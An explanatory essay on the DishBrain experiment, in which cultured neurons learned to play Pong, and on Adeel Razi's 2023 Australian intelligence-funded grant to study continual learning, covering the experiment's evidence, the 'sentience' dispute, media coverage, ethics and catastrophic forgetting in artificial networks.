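# Adeel Razi's synthetic biological intelligence program and its 2023 Australian intelligence grant

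## Razi's program and the DishBrain experiment

A team centred on the Melbourne company Cortical Labs and Monash University coined the term synthetic biological intelligence (SBI) for goal-directed behaviour by living neurons grown in a dish and connected to a computer. In 2022 the team published DishBrain, a system in which a layer of neurons on an electrode chip controls the paddle in a simplified game of Pong. In July 2023 Adeel Razi's SBI program won almost A$600,000 from an Australian fund for intelligence and security research.

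Adeel Razi is a computational neuroscientist who directs Monash's Computational & Systems Neuroscience Laboratory. In an interview with Do (2023) for the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, Razi said he contributed academic leadership, computational expertise and the theoretical framework to DishBrain. He argues that living neurons are the only architecture known to support general adaptive intelligence and that a brain runs on about as much energy as a lightbulb, so cells might serve as "cheap computational units" on biological chips. Razi calls this "truly futuristic sci-fi stuff" and gives 2040 as the roadmap. In the nearer term, small living networks could be used to test ideas about how brains work, including how they learn new tasks without losing old ones, which became the subject of the grant.

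### One cycle of the game

For *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022), Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues dissected cortical cells from mouse embryos and grew human cortical neurons from stem cells. Each type settles on the chip as a single layer and forms connections over weeks. The mouse cultures were ready after about ten days and the human ones after about eighty. The system can read 1,024 of the chip's roughly 26,000 electrodes at a time.

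The team put roughly 800,000 cells on each chip for the mouse cultures and about a million for most of the human ones. The paper gives both figures. Science in Public's media release of October 2022, *Human brain cells in a dish learn to play Pong*, gives the mouse figure under a headline about human cells, and the later grant announcement also gives 800,000.

Each cycle begins with eight electrodes in a "sensory" area of the chip signaling the ball's position to the culture in two codes at once. The active electrode indicates where the ball is relative to the paddle along the paddle's line of travel (place coding). The pulse rate indicates how close the ball is to the paddle's wall, rising steadily from 4 pulses a second at the far wall to 40 at the paddle's wall (rate coding).

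Meanwhile the computer counts the neurons' electrical spikes in separate "motor" regions every 10 milliseconds. More activity in one set of regions moves the paddle up, and more in the other moves it down. The team fixed these regions in advance, regardless of where the cells lay. Cultures rarely fire evenly across the chip, and an uneven one would drive the paddle to an edge, so the software scales activity in both sets of regions towards the same target rate. There is no other processing between the neurons and the paddle, such as a trained decoder that could do the learning instead of the cells.

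If the paddle meets the ball, all eight electrodes fire together at 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second, and play continues. If it misses, the culture receives four seconds of pulses at random electrodes and times, then a pause of about four seconds, and the ball restarts in a random direction. This is a closed loop, because the neurons' activity changes the signals they receive next. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same team, reports about 69 rallies in an average 20-minute session. At about eight seconds per miss, a culture spends about nine of those 20 minutes receiving random pulses or waiting.

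### Why random pulses should teach anything

Kagan, the chief scientific officer of Cortical Labs, explained in the Science in Public release that the team had no access to dopamine systems or any other incentive to reward the neurons, so it turned to the free energy principle, which does not require one. The principle comes from Karl Friston, a theoretical neuroscientist at University College London and a co-author of the paper. It holds that self-organizing systems act and adapt to keep their sensory input predictable.

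A system can reduce the mismatch between its predictions and what it senses by revising its internal model or by acting on the world to make its predictions come true. The second method is called active inference. Random pulses have no pattern, so the culture can't learn to predict them. It can only act to avoid them, which in this game means hitting the ball, so it needs no separate signal that hitting is good.

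The quantity that the theory has systems minimize is variational free energy, F. Write o for the sensory input, s for its hidden causes in the world, and q(s) for the system's current best guess about those causes. Then:

F = −ln p(o) + D[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] ≥ −ln p(o)

The term −ln p(o) is the "surprise" of the input, which is large when the input is improbable under the system's model. Its average over time is entropy. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the guess is from the best possible one, and it is never negative. Free energy is therefore an upper bound on surprise, so a system that lowers its free energy limits its surprise.

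Nobody can measure q(s) directly in a culture either, so Kagan and colleagues used the entropy of the neurons' responses as a proxy for average surprise. They divided the chip into 18 patches, estimated the probability p of a spike in 100-millisecond windows, and computed −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). As they predicted, this entropy was lower during play and jumped after the random pulses.

This support is weaker than it seems because the theory concerns surprise at what the neurons receive, while the proxy measures what they emit. Entropy in this formula also rises with the firing rate as long as p is below one half, and the team chose a voltage for the random pulses that was strong enough to force cells to fire. The jump in entropy did remain after a correction for the number of spikes. But the reported drop is between play and rest, when the cultures received no stimulation, rather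 than between poor early play and better late play.

### What the cultures did

The main experiment covered 399 sessions: 101 with mouse cultures, 138 with human cultures, and 160 with controls. In 80 of the control sessions, the chip held only nutrient fluid. In 42, living cultures moved the paddle without receiving any signals, and in 38, random noise moved the paddle in a computer simulation. The fluid-only chips were an important control because the team had found during pilot work that its own stimulation was leaking into the recordings and could be mistaken for neural activity. The team had to rewrite the software that screened this out.

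Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes of each session with the last fifteen. Average rally length (hits per miss) rose significantly in the mouse and human cultures but in none of the controls, which included electrically inactive kidney cells. In the later period, both kinds of culture outperformed every control group. More paddle movement did not explain the result, since the noise-driven paddle moved the most without performing any better.

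The size of the gain is harder to determine because the paper plots average rally lengths without stating them in its text. It does report test statistics, t = 6.15 for the mouse cultures and t = 10.44 for the human ones. Dividing each by the square root of the number of sessions gives a rough effect size, an average improvement of about 0.6 standard deviations for mouse cells and 0.9 for human cells, where the standard deviation measures how much the change varied between sessions. By convention, these are medium and large effects. Play remained modest, however, and the experiment counted any rally of more than three hits as "long".

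Several details slightly weaken the headline result. The human cultures began significantly worse than the fluid-only and noise-driven controls, so part of their large gain was recovery from a bad start. By the end, they outperformed only the noise-driven controls on long rallies. The mouse cultures did not miss the first ball significantly less often than the fluid-only chips did. The 239 culture sessions came from just 20 cultures, and repeated sessions with one culture are not independent. The paper's tiny p values (around 10⁻¹⁹ for the human cells) therefore overstate the certainty if each session counts as a separate observation. The team did not randomize the experiments or blind the people running them, but it blinded the analysis where possible.

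A second experiment, of 486 sessions, varied the feedback. One group of cultures got the standard treatment. For a second group, silence of equal length replaced the random pulses, and the ball still restarted in a random direction. A third group got no feedback, so after a miss the ball bounced off the back wall and play continued, with the eight electrodes still signalling its position. Only the cultures with standard feedback improved significantly over the session. In the last fifteen minutes they outplayed both other groups, and the silent group outplayed the one without feedback by a smaller margin. Information about the ball's position was therefore not enough without a change in stimulation after a miss.

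### Learning, or something less

The two experiments together make a decent case that the cultures learned, if learning means that behaviour improves with experience, and only when consequences follow from the behaviour. Changes in the cultures' activity were consistent with this. Activity in the sensory area tracked activity in the motor regions more closely during play than at rest, and the two motor regions became less likely to fire together over the first five minutes, although time accounted for only about 1% of the variation in that measure. Overall firing stayed level, so the cultures had not just become more excitable.

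The DishBrain experiment is weak evidence of learning if learning has to last. Kagan and colleagues did not robustly observe improvement from one day to the next, and the cultures seemed to start afresh each session. This is an awkward starting point for a program meant to study how neurons keep old skills, and the day-by-day results need a closer look.

The experiment also lacked a control in which cultures received the same bursts of stimulation at moments unrelated to their own play. The resting cultures got no stimulation, and the ones without feedback got only the ball signal. Extra electrical stimulation might happen to rewire a culture so that its sensory area is coupled more tightly to the motor regions, which would help the paddle follow the ball even if the stimulation had nothing to do with misses. The team split the motor regions to prevent a direct path from input to paddle,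 which makes this less likely but does not rule it out. The paper lists stimulation "decoupled from the environment" among the experiments still to do.

Tara Spires-Jones, a neuroscientist at the University of Edinburgh with no stake in the work, took roughly this middle position when the study was published. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study* (2022), she called the experiment robustly conducted and its result unsurprising, since networks of neurons change their firing in response to input. She described what the dishes showed as "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses".

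### Other explanations for the same result

Even if the cultures learned, they may not have learned for the reason the free energy principle gives. The signals after a hit and a miss differ in voltage, frequency and duration as well as predictability. The hit signal runs at 75 millivolts and 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second, while the miss signal runs at 150 millivolts and 5 pulses a second for four seconds. Any of these differences could have caused the learning.

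Takuya Isomura, a neuroscientist at the RIKEN Center for Brain Science in Japan, said in Scientific American's *Neurons in a Dish Learn to Play Pong* that it was not yet clear whether the neurons were responding to predictability or to some other aspect of the signals. His doubt carries weight because he does not oppose the theory, which he and Friston had earlier applied to cultured neurons.

Kagan and colleagues describe one such alternative themselves. Fast, regular firing is known to strengthen connections between neurons, so the burst after a hit may stabilize the wiring that had just produced the hit, and the long, random stimulation after a miss may disrupt the wiring that produced the miss. The team offers this as a mechanism by which the free energy principle might operate, but it would work just as well without the principle.

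The comparison of feedback types does not establish that unpredictability drives learning. The team interprets the results as a gradient, with cultures learning more when the consequence of a miss is less predictable. But the silent condition removed the pulse after a hit as well as the noise after a miss, so its weaker result could come from either change. The entropy measure does not resolve this, since entropy rose more after silence than after the random pulses, even though the cultures learned less with silence. The team responds that entropy inside the culture need not mirror entropy in the signal, and calls its findings supportive but "not conclusive". A better test would follow a miss with pulses of the same voltage, number and duration in a fixed, regular pattern. If cultures learned equally well from those, unpredictability would not be the cause.

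In *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (Friston, Salvatori and colleagues, 2023), several of the same researchers made the stronger claim that reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from rewards, cannot explain the Pong result because no one knows what a culture finds rewarding. They also simulated the experiment. Their artificial agent started with no knowledge of how the game worked, received random input whenever it missed, and chose its actions only to avoid ambiguous outcomes. After about a minute of simulated play, it produced rallies of one to seven hits.

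The simulation shows that avoiding unpredictability is enough to produce this kind of play, but not that the living cultures play for that reason. The argument against reinforcement learning also conflates what experimenters know with what is true of the cells, since a burst of regular pulses could act as a reward for a culture even if no one knew beforehand that it would.

### The quarrel over "sentience"

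Much of the public argument was about the paper's vocabulary rather than these questions. The title included the claim that the neurons "exhibit sentience", and the conclusion referred to "intelligent and sentient behavior". Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) disputed that conclusion in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, a letter in the same journal, *Neuron*. They wrote that the paper had drawn favourable press but also a widespread negative reaction among scientists, which they considered legitimate. According to its author notes, Ilya Monosov and Emmanuel Procyk wrote the letter, and 28 other researchers, most of them neuroscientists, signed it.

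In *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied that they had meant "sentience" in a deflationary sense. The 2022 paper had defined it as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Such words have narrow technical senses in the literature on the free energy principle, where "surprise" is a quantity of information and a "belief" is a probability distribution. The reply also said that at least 71 definitions of intelligence were in circulation and that theirs agreed with many of them. Kagan, Razi and colleagues denied overselling the work, proposed that papers include glossaries, and conceded that they had left out earlier studies the critics named.

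The defence is fair for the body of the paper. Nobody on the team claimed that the dish had feelings, and Kagan told Scientific American that the cultures showed no signs of consciousness. But the title and the media release can be read without the paper's definitions, and in the release Razi spoke of cell cultures performing a task "in which they exhibit sentience". Readers who take sentience to mean the capacity to feel, as most people do, had no way of knowing that the team meant something else.

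By the end of 2023, Friston and colleagues had also changed their definition, reserving "sentient behaviour" for systems that choose actions by predicting their sensory consequences. On their account, this might include insects but not thermostats, and the cultures may qualify. They did not call the cultures' behaviour "intentional", which requires working back from a goal, because the cultures never played as fluently as the goal-directed simulation. The new definition of "sentient" claims more than the 2022 one and needs more evidence. The recordings clearly show that the cultures are responsive, but researchers can only infer that a culture models the consequences of its actions, and that inference rests largely on the simulation.

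*Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) avoids the word "sentience" because it is too prone to confusion. It cites the DishBrain papers as using the word to mean mere responsiveness, and other work as using it to mean having experiences that feel good or bad.

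## The 2023 grant: who paid, what it promised and how people reacted

Nine months after the Pong result appeared, the Australian government awarded almost A$600,000 for the next stage of the work. The money came from the National Intelligence and Security Discovery Research Grants (NISDRG) program, which funds basic university research of interest to the country's intelligence and security agencies. Many news reports called it military money, which is probably wrong. The announcement mixed plans for a fairly small laboratory project with much longer-term hopes.

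### How the round worked

In 2017 an official review of Australia's intelligence agencies recommended that they make more systematic use of outside science and technology. According to the Australian Research Council, the Office of National Intelligence (ONI), which coordinates those agencies and answers for them to the Prime Minister, responded by setting up the National Intelligence and Security Discovery Research Grants (NISDRG). The council handles the applications on behalf of the bodies that fund the grants.

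The round for funding starting in 2023 had two streams. ONI was responsible for the Intelligence Challenges, and the Department of Defence's National Security Science and Technology Centre was responsible for the National Security Challenges. The University of Melbourne's guide for applicants, *National Intelligence and Security Discovery Research Grants (NISDRG)*, gives the terms. Each grant was worth between A$400,000 and A$600,000 for up to three years, so Razi's award was close to the maximum. Winners could spend it on research staff, students, equipment, lab supplies and travel. Project quality and benefit made up 60% of an application's score, the investigators' record and capability 25%, and feasibility and commitment 15%.

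According to the guide, the program's purpose is fundamental research and its objectives include adding to openly available work, so the grant is quite different from a contract to build something secret.

Teams had to submit a short expression of interest by 19 August 2022, and only invited teams could submit a full application, due on 7 November. The DishBrain paper came out in October, while those teams were writing their applications, and may have helped Razi's chances.

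The Australian Research Council's *Funding Announcement* for the intelligence stream gives a 37% success rate for expressions of interest. That rate covers only the first stage, so the share of applicants who won a grant was lower unless every invited application succeeded. The council released the outcomes of both streams on 19 July 2023.

### Which intelligence problem the project might serve

Monash University's award announcement, *Research to merge human brain cells with AI secures national defence funding*, does not identify the official category the project fell under. The Australian Research Council's *National Intelligence and Security Discovery Research Grants Program* lists eight categories for the intelligence call, including covert collection, space, cyber operations and influencing human behaviour. Two of the eight look like possible fits.

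Challenge 4 covers emerging biology and materials science. ONI wanted methods and devices from these fields that would create new options for intelligence missions, and ways to detect and counter the threats they might pose. Its examples include synthetic biology, human-machine interfaces and the convergence of nano-, bio- and information technologies. Challenge 7 covers machine learning that can extract useful intelligence from large, patchy or incomplete data fast enough to respond to emerging threats. A system that kept learning from new data without losing what it had already learned would be useful for this.

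Challenge 4 seems the better match. Razi described the program as merging artificial intelligence and synthetic biology, which is very close to the call's example of converging technologies. Challenge 4 also mentions exploiting advances in machine learning. But this is a guess from the wording, and the project could have been submitted under either challenge.

### Who paid

Monash's announcement names the grant program but not the agency that funded it, though the headline includes the word "defence". It also omits the exact sum, grant number and project length.

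The best evidence is that Defence approved no applications for funding starting in 2023, according to the Australian Research Council's *Funding Announcement* for the National Security Challenges. The program's only other stream was ONI's, so Razi's grant must have come through that one.

The subject matter supports the same conclusion. The Defence version of the Australian Research Council's *National Intelligence and Security Discovery Research Grants Program* was for research on emergency response, border security and forensic science. It mentions machine learning several times, mostly for finding patterns in data, but has nothing on synthetic biology or new kinds of computer.

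It is still an inference that ONI supplied the money, because Defence could in principle have contributed to the intelligence stream without disclosing it. The official notice inviting applications to that stream, reprinted in Australian Tenders' *NISDRG (Intelligence Challenges) for funding commencing in 2023* (2022), makes this less likely because it names only ONI as the body the council was acting for.

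Defence awarded nothing in 2023, but people understandably credited it with the grant. ONI and Defence had jointly funded the previous round, and Australia's Chief Defence Scientist, Tanya Monro, announced that round's ten winners, according to the National Intelligence Community's *Funding for innovative intelligence research announced*. Monash was among the winning universities that time too. In 2023 the two bodies again announced the results together, according to the Australian Research Council's *RGS Update* (2023).

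Defence then seems to have dropped out. The guidelines for the next round, the Office of National Intelligence's *National Intelligence and Security Discovery Research Grants (NISDRG) 2023* (2023), came out the same day as the 2023 results and list only ONI as the responsible agency. For that round, ONI offered up to A$8 million for ten grants and raised the maximum grant to A$800,000, according to Deakin University's *National Intelligence and Security Discovery Research Grant Programs*. ONI has since renamed the program the National Intelligence Discovery Grants.

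Razi's project is not very unusual among those the grant scheme has funded. Future Campus' *New Frontiers In National Security* (2026) lists the newest ten grants, each just under A$800,000, and compares some of them to plots for the television series *Black Mirror*. One grant funds a project at the Australian National University that will use AI tools in synthetic biology to find harmful biological sequences that current methods miss.

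### What the money was for

The grant funded a narrow project in which Razi's team would grow human brain cells in a dish and study the biological mechanisms of continual learning, the ability to pick up new skills while keeping old ones. Artificial neural networks tend to lose an earlier skill when they learn a new one, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, which brains are much better at avoiding. Razi said the team would use the grant to build better AI that replicates the way living networks learn.

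In the announcement, Razi said the work would help the team scale up its hardware and methods until they became "a viable replacement for in silico computing", meaning computing on silicon chips. The announcement also said the technology might eventually outperform silicon hardware. Razi expected it to affect planning, robotics, automation, brain-machine interfaces and drug discovery, "giving Australia a significant strategic advantage".

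Monash presents as one path two projects that could succeed or fail separately. If neurons have a special way of keeping old skills, engineers could copy it in software and run it on ordinary chips. Replacing the chips with cells is a hardware project, and it would need cells that compute well enough to justify keeping them alive, whether or not anyone understands how they learn. Freethink's *Australian military is funding a computer chip merged with human brain cells* separates the two projects more clearly than Monash does, treating better AI as the short-term goal and biological computers as the long-term one.

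The budget only makes sense for the first of these. Over the maximum three years, A$600,000 is A$200,000 a year, perhaps enough for one or two researchers and their supplies. Razi's roadmap for biological chips runs to 2040. Thomas Hartung, a toxicologist at Johns Hopkins University, is enthusiastic about the field and has written with Kagan about computing with brain tissue. Freethink reports that even he thinks a system with the brain power of a mouse might be decades away.

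The "strategic advantage" is also Razi's claim, not ONI's. The announcement's explanation of why the project won isn't ONI's either. Monash says it won because future machines, such as self-driving cars and trucks, autonomous drones, delivery robots, and smart handheld and wearable devices, will need to learn throughout their lifetimes. Drones have the most obvious military use, but the announcement mentions them as one kind of machine that would benefit from continual learning. It describes no weapon and no plan to put neurons in a drone.

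The funder probably had a practical interest in the work. Its call for proposals was for science that could serve intelligence missions, and a learning method good enough for delivery robots would also work in surveillance drones. The grant paid for basic research with possible civilian and intelligence uses, which is the kind of research the grant program exists to fund.

### Two headlines for one announcement

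Monash University's announcement exists in two versions with the same main text. The first has "national defence funding" in its headline. The second, *Research to merge human brain cells with AI secures prestigious grant funding*, adds closing comments from Kagan, who welcomed the money, echoed Razi's case for living neurons and hoped the grant would help start an Australian industry. Kagan was speaking as a founder-level figure at Cortical Labs, a partner in the project, rather than as an outside supporter.

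The defence headline probably came first. Monash University used it in the copy it released in July 2023 through Medianet, a press-release service, under the categories "Biotechnology" and "Defence". BioMelbourne's *Research to merge human brain cells with AI secures prestigious grant funding* (2023), a repost by an industry network, has the other headline and is dated 27 July, eight days after the results came out. The order is uncertain because the Medianet copy shows no exact day. Neither version mentions the change of headline.

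If ONI paid, "defence" was the wrong word. "Prestigious" is safer, but it leaves readers no wiser about where the money came from.

Both headlines also describe the research as merging human brain cells with AI, a phrase that probably shaped the coverage more than the funder's name did. "Merge" suggests a hybrid mind, which is much stranger than anything the announcement goes on to describe. The Pong experiment involved no AI, and the new project was to study living cells and then use the findings to build AI.

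### How the press described it

Some outlets described the grant in neutral terms. Two days after the results, Musto (2023) called the money federal funding in a Fox News report, *Australian DishBrain researchers receive more than $400K to merge AI*, which mostly relayed Monash's text. Bushell-Embling (2023) did much the same for the technology trade press in *Monash researchers win grant for brain-AI synthesis*. Tech.co's *A Research Team Plans to Merge AI with Human Brain Cells* mentioned government funding and said the project was likely to raise ethical and existential questions.

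Other reports described the grant as military funding. Freethink reported that the Australian military was paying for "mini-brains", although the cultures are flat layers of cells, not the three-dimensional tissue that word usually means. Contact's *Defence funds study to merge human brains and AI chips* said Defence's science arm ran the program, but the Australian Research Council ran it. Tom's Hardware's *DishBrain Mixes Human and Mouse Brain Cells With AI, Receives Military Funding* correctly named ONI as the source but called the grant a military investment, although ONI is not part of the armed forces.

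A third group of reports focused on intelligence funding. Tangermann's *Insane in the Membrane* credited ONI alone, which fits the official record best. Blaze Media's *Intelligence agency funding research to merge AI with human brain cells* named only an intelligence agency in its headline, but also quoted a Guardian report that attributed the grant to both defence and ONI.

Blaze Media reported that Cortical Labs had raised US$10 million in April 2023 from investors including In-Q-Tel, the venture capital arm of the US Central Intelligence Agency. Most of the coverage missed this. The round was about 25 times the size of the Australian grant. This separate investment in the company does not show that the CIA had any part in Razi's project, but anyone worried about intelligence agencies' interest in this technology has more reason to look at the company's investors than at the grant.

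### Objections to the money and to the technology

Much of the unease in the coverage was about what the technology might become. In Tom's Hardware, the freelance writer Francisco Pires worried that it could appear in "something even more military-oriented", such as a drone system that chooses to kill its human handler. He did not claim that the grant was paying for such a weapon.

Only a few readers commented under that article, all anonymously, so their remarks are weak evidence of public opinion, but they show how the subjects got mixed up. One reader, the only one to criticize the funding directly, complained about the military spending taxpayers' money on any crazy idea. Another set the funding aside and hoped for treatments for brain diseases. A third asked whose brain cells the team had used and where the guardrails were, and a fourth joked about a president turning people into drones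 at the push of a button.

Fox News, Freethink, Blaze Media and Tom's Hardware reported no organised opposition to the grant, such as a petition, protest or campaign. Scientists did object to DishBrain in public, but that quarrel was over "sentience", not the funding.

The coverage did not adequately explain whose cells the team used. The human neurons came from induced pluripotent stem cells, which researchers make by reprogramming ordinary adult cells, so no one had to collect cells from human embryos. Those adult cells still came from a donor, and someone who agreed to medical research might feel differently about computing research for an intelligence agency. In *Playing Brains*, Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023) list consent, stewardship and ownership among the recognised concerns about lab-grown brain tissue, but they do not pursue them for DishBrain. Monash's announcement does not discuss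 donors.

### Could a culture suffer?

Milford and colleagues, who are ethicists, worry mainly about suffering. Their article came out three months after the grant but covers only the technology, not the funding or any military use. They found the ethics statement in the original DishBrain paper surprisingly short. In it, the DishBrain researchers reported that the experiments had institutional approval and followed Australia's national codes for human and animal research, but they wrote little about the cultures themselves.

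Their argument uses the DishBrain team's own theory, the free energy principle, according to which the cultures act to avoid unpredictable input. Friston has also worked with the neuropsychologist Mark Solms on a theory of consciousness in which rising uncertainty feels unpleasant and falling uncertainty feels pleasant. If both theories are right and a culture like this ever became conscious, training it would repeatedly make it feel bad, because it receives random pulses after each miss.

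Milford and colleagues assess DishBrain against four conditions for suffering proposed by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger. The system must be conscious, have a model of itself so that it experiences the suffering as its own, have preferences that the world can frustrate, and be unable to detach itself from the bad state that results. They doubt that DishBrain is conscious, because a culture has about a million neurons and a human brain has nearly a hundred billion. They leave open whether it has a model of itself, though they find it not unreasonable to consider a rudimentary one. They think the free energy principle implies that it has preferences that can be frustrated, and they see no reason to expect that human neurons could detach themselves from a bad state.

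They find no clear evidence of suffering in DishBrain but conclude that the team's own assumptions do not rule it out, especially for larger successors. Until researchers agree on what consciousness is and how to measure it, they want strict limits on the number and type of neurons, the uses of the cultures and the length of experiments. They do not call for a moratorium on the whole field.

In a 2022 commentary that Milford and colleagues discuss, Kagan and three co-authors had already argued against this kind of precaution. They distinguished responding to stimuli from being conscious, pointed to the lack of evidence for consciousness in current lab-grown brain tissue, and warned that a ban could be unethical given the possible medical benefits. Milford and colleagues fairly reply that Cortical Labs had told the public in 2021 that "we don't know what we're making", which weakens the company's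 case against precaution.

The case that present cultures suffer is nevertheless weak. It depends on a contested theory of consciousness, and someone can accept the free energy principle as an account of behaviour without accepting that prediction errors feel like anything. The principle is also unproven as an account of the cultures' behaviour. Measurement would not settle the matter soon either. Milford and colleagues consider a clinical index that estimates consciousness from the complexity of a brain's response to a magnetic pulse, but they expect a network this small to score too low for the result to mean much.

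The argument gets stronger as the cultures grow, which makes it relevant to the grant. Studying continual learning takes longer experiments, because researchers have to train cultures on several tasks and test them again later, and a replacement for silicon would presumably need far more cells. The limits that Milford and colleagues propose would therefore restrict both the experiment length and the culture size that Razi hoped to scale up.

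## Learning new tasks without forgetting old ones

Brains retain old skills better than artificial neural networks do, though the difference is smaller than Monash University suggested in 2023. A dish of neurons is not a brain, so this comparison also doesn't establish whether it would retain skills more like a brain or an artificial network.

### Why artificial networks forget

An artificial neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce only the error on the current examples. Many weights are used for several tasks, so training on a new task can make the network worse at an old one.

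Two weights are enough to show this. Suppose one weight, w, affects both tasks and the other, v, affects only task B. In task A the network outputs w, and the right answer is 1. In task B it outputs w + v, and the right answer is 3. Both weights start at zero.

Training on A raises w to 1 and brings the error on A to zero. Training on B then has to raise the sum w + v from 1 to 3. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. Both weights have the same effect here, so each rises by 1. The network now gets B right, but its answer on A has changed from 1 to 2.

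| Stage | w | v | Squared error on A | Squared error on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| After ordinary training on B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After training on B with a remedy | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The network could solve both tasks perfectly with w = 1 and v = 2. It forgot A because training on B did not favour that solution over the many others that also solve B.

### Two remedies

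The simplest remedy is replay, which means mixing old examples into the new training. The network in the example would then minimize the combined error (w − 1)² + (w + v − 3)², which is zero only at w = 1 and v = 2. But replay requires storing the old examples and continuing to train on them, which takes more memory and computing as the number of tasks grows.

Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs no old examples. It penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for the old task. While learning B, the network minimizes:

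L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

L_B is the error on task B, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*ᵢ is its value after training on task A. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how much performance on A would drop if that weight changed. λ sets how much the old task matters relative to the new one.

In the example, F is 0 for v, because A does not depend on v, and can be set to 1 for w. With λ = 1 and L_B as half the squared error, the network minimizes ½(w + v − 3)² + ½(w − 1)². Both terms are zero at w = 1 and v = 2, so the penalty keeps w at 1 and the network learns B by changing only v.

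This works so well because v was free to change. If B depended on w alone, no value of w could satisfy both tasks, and the same penalty would leave w at 2, which is off by 1 for each task. As a network learns more tasks, more of its weights become important to them, leaving fewer free to change, so protecting old skills makes new ones harder to learn.

### Whether current AI can do it

In its announcement, Monash defined continual learning broadly to include gaining new skills without compromising old ones, adapting to change and applying earlier knowledge to new tasks, all while saving computing power, memory and energy. It added, "Current AI cannot do this." That claim was defensible if it meant that AI could not do all of these things together as well as a person does, but it was too strong if it referred only to forgetting, because both remedies already existed in 2023.

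Later research makes it harder to defend. *The Neural Division of Labor* (2026) tested networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten numerals, with the ten digits split into two tasks. The networks learned the first group of digits and then the second, without seeing the first images again. One densely connected network's accuracy on the earlier digits fell to 20–30%. The paper's own network, which has sparse connections and communicates in brief pulses as neurons do, largely kept its accuracy. So did a dense network of a different design, as long as the first task had no more than six digits.

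Telling ten digits apart is an easy problem, so this is weak evidence about large systems. The same researchers also still describe forgetting as a defect of standard networks. But an artificial network can learn a second task and keep most of its ability on the first. It would be fairer for Monash to say that ordinary training causes forgetting and that the known remedies reduce it but have drawbacks.

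Large language models avoid part of the problem. Developers train them on many kinds of text mixed together, which works rather like constant replay. The models can also use new information in a prompt without changing their weights. Both methods reduce the practical need for continual learning in Monash's sense, though neither is an example of it.

Researchers have also taken ideas about forgetting from living brains without growing neurons in dishes. *Reducing Catastrophic Forgetting With Associative Learning* describes a two-layer circuit that fruit flies use to learn which smells are good or bad. In the first layer, different smells activate separate groups of neurons. In the second, learning changes only the connections from the neurons that the smell activated, so the fly mostly avoids having a shared w like the one in the example above.

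Cultures therefore have to offer something that studies of whole animals do not. In the interview with Do, Razi says that living cultures can replace inaccurate simulations. Experimenters can also control every outside signal that neurons in a dish receive, which is impossible in an animal. These are reasonable arguments for using cultures, provided that the cultures can form memories.

### Razi's plan

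In the same interview, five months before the grant, Razi said the team would first test whether cultures can learn several tasks without forgetting the first. It would then study how brains store new memories without losing earlier ones, through mechanisms such as replay and neurogenesis, and use the findings to build better AI.

In brains, replay occurs when neurons that were active during an experience fire again in a similar pattern during rest or sleep, which probably helps stabilize the memory. The machine-learning remedy loosely copies this process. Neurogenesis is the birth of new neurons, which might store new memories without overwriting old ones, much as the spare weight v did.

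The later steps depend on the first, because a culture that does not retain old tasks has no retention mechanism to find. Success is far from guaranteed, since brains have specialized regions, sleep cycles and chemical signals that help determine what is retained, and a single layer of cortical cells has little of this. Its connections presumably serve more than one task, as w does, so it could forget for the same reason an artificial network does.

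### A test that would settle it

A decisive experiment would train cultures on task A, train them on task B, and then test them on A again without letting them relearn it. It would need two control groups. Cultures that learned only A and then rested would show how much of the skill fades with time alone. Cultures that never trained on either task would show how well a culture plays A by luck, and they should receive similar amounts of stimulation unconnected to their play. The result could then be a single number:

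retention = (A-then-B score − untrained score) / (A-only score − untrained score)

Suppose untrained cultures average 1.0 hits per miss, A-only cultures 1.5, and cultures that learned A and then B 1.4. Retention would be (1.4 − 1.0) / (1.5 − 1.0), or 80%, so learning B would have erased a fifth of the skill the cultures would otherwise have kept. If the A-only cultures did no better than the untrained ones, the formula would be meaningless, because there would be no lasting skill for B to disrupt.

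DishBrain cultures can improve within five minutes, so the final test has to leave out the signals that follow hits and misses, or it will measure relearning. The two tasks also have to compete for the same neurons. Task B might be Pong with the "up" and "down" regions swapped. An extra signal would mark which game is being played, because otherwise no learner could know which rule to follow. Because the question is whether neurons do better than machines, an artificial network should go through the same sequence, with and without the remedies.

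The original equipment could have handled all of this. Kagan and colleagues found in pilot work that cells tolerated only about an hour and a half of testing, probably because the wells warmed up and fluid evaporated. Two 20-minute games and a five-minute test would take half that time. Testing memory over days would require repeated sessions, which the team also ran.

### What the 2022 cultures remembered

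The published DishBrain study falls well short of this test. Kagan and colleagues used only one game, so they could not show whether learning a task B causes catastrophic forgetting of task A. The study does have some evidence on whether cultures retain task A from one day to the next, which is the minimum the test requires.

In the feedback experiment, cultures played three sessions a day for three days, and the team found no significant change across days. That comparison used the last fifteen minutes of play, but the start of a session is a better place to look for memory. A culture that remembered the previous day's game should start better than it did the day before, even if it ends at the same level.

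Kagan and colleagues were not surprised that the cultures seemed to start over each session, because cortical cells in a living brain are not specialized for long-term memory. They suggested trying other types of neuron or more complex structures.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Many neuroscientists think that the cortex does store long-term memories and that the hippocampus helps form them. The cultures were also changing on their own. In human cultures grown by a faster method, the average firing rate rose considerably over the days of testing. A network that keeps changing might lose a skill even without learning a new one, and an A-only control would measure that loss.

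The evidence for the mechanisms Razi named is even thinner. Mature neurons do not divide, so new ones must come from other cells that do. Kagan and colleagues stained one type of human culture for Ki67, a marker of dividing cells, and found none, so that culture offers no evidence of neurogenesis. They treated the faster-growing human cultures with a drug to stop support cells from dividing, which would probably also have suppressed any cells that could produce new neurons. A study of neurogenesis would need a different preparation.

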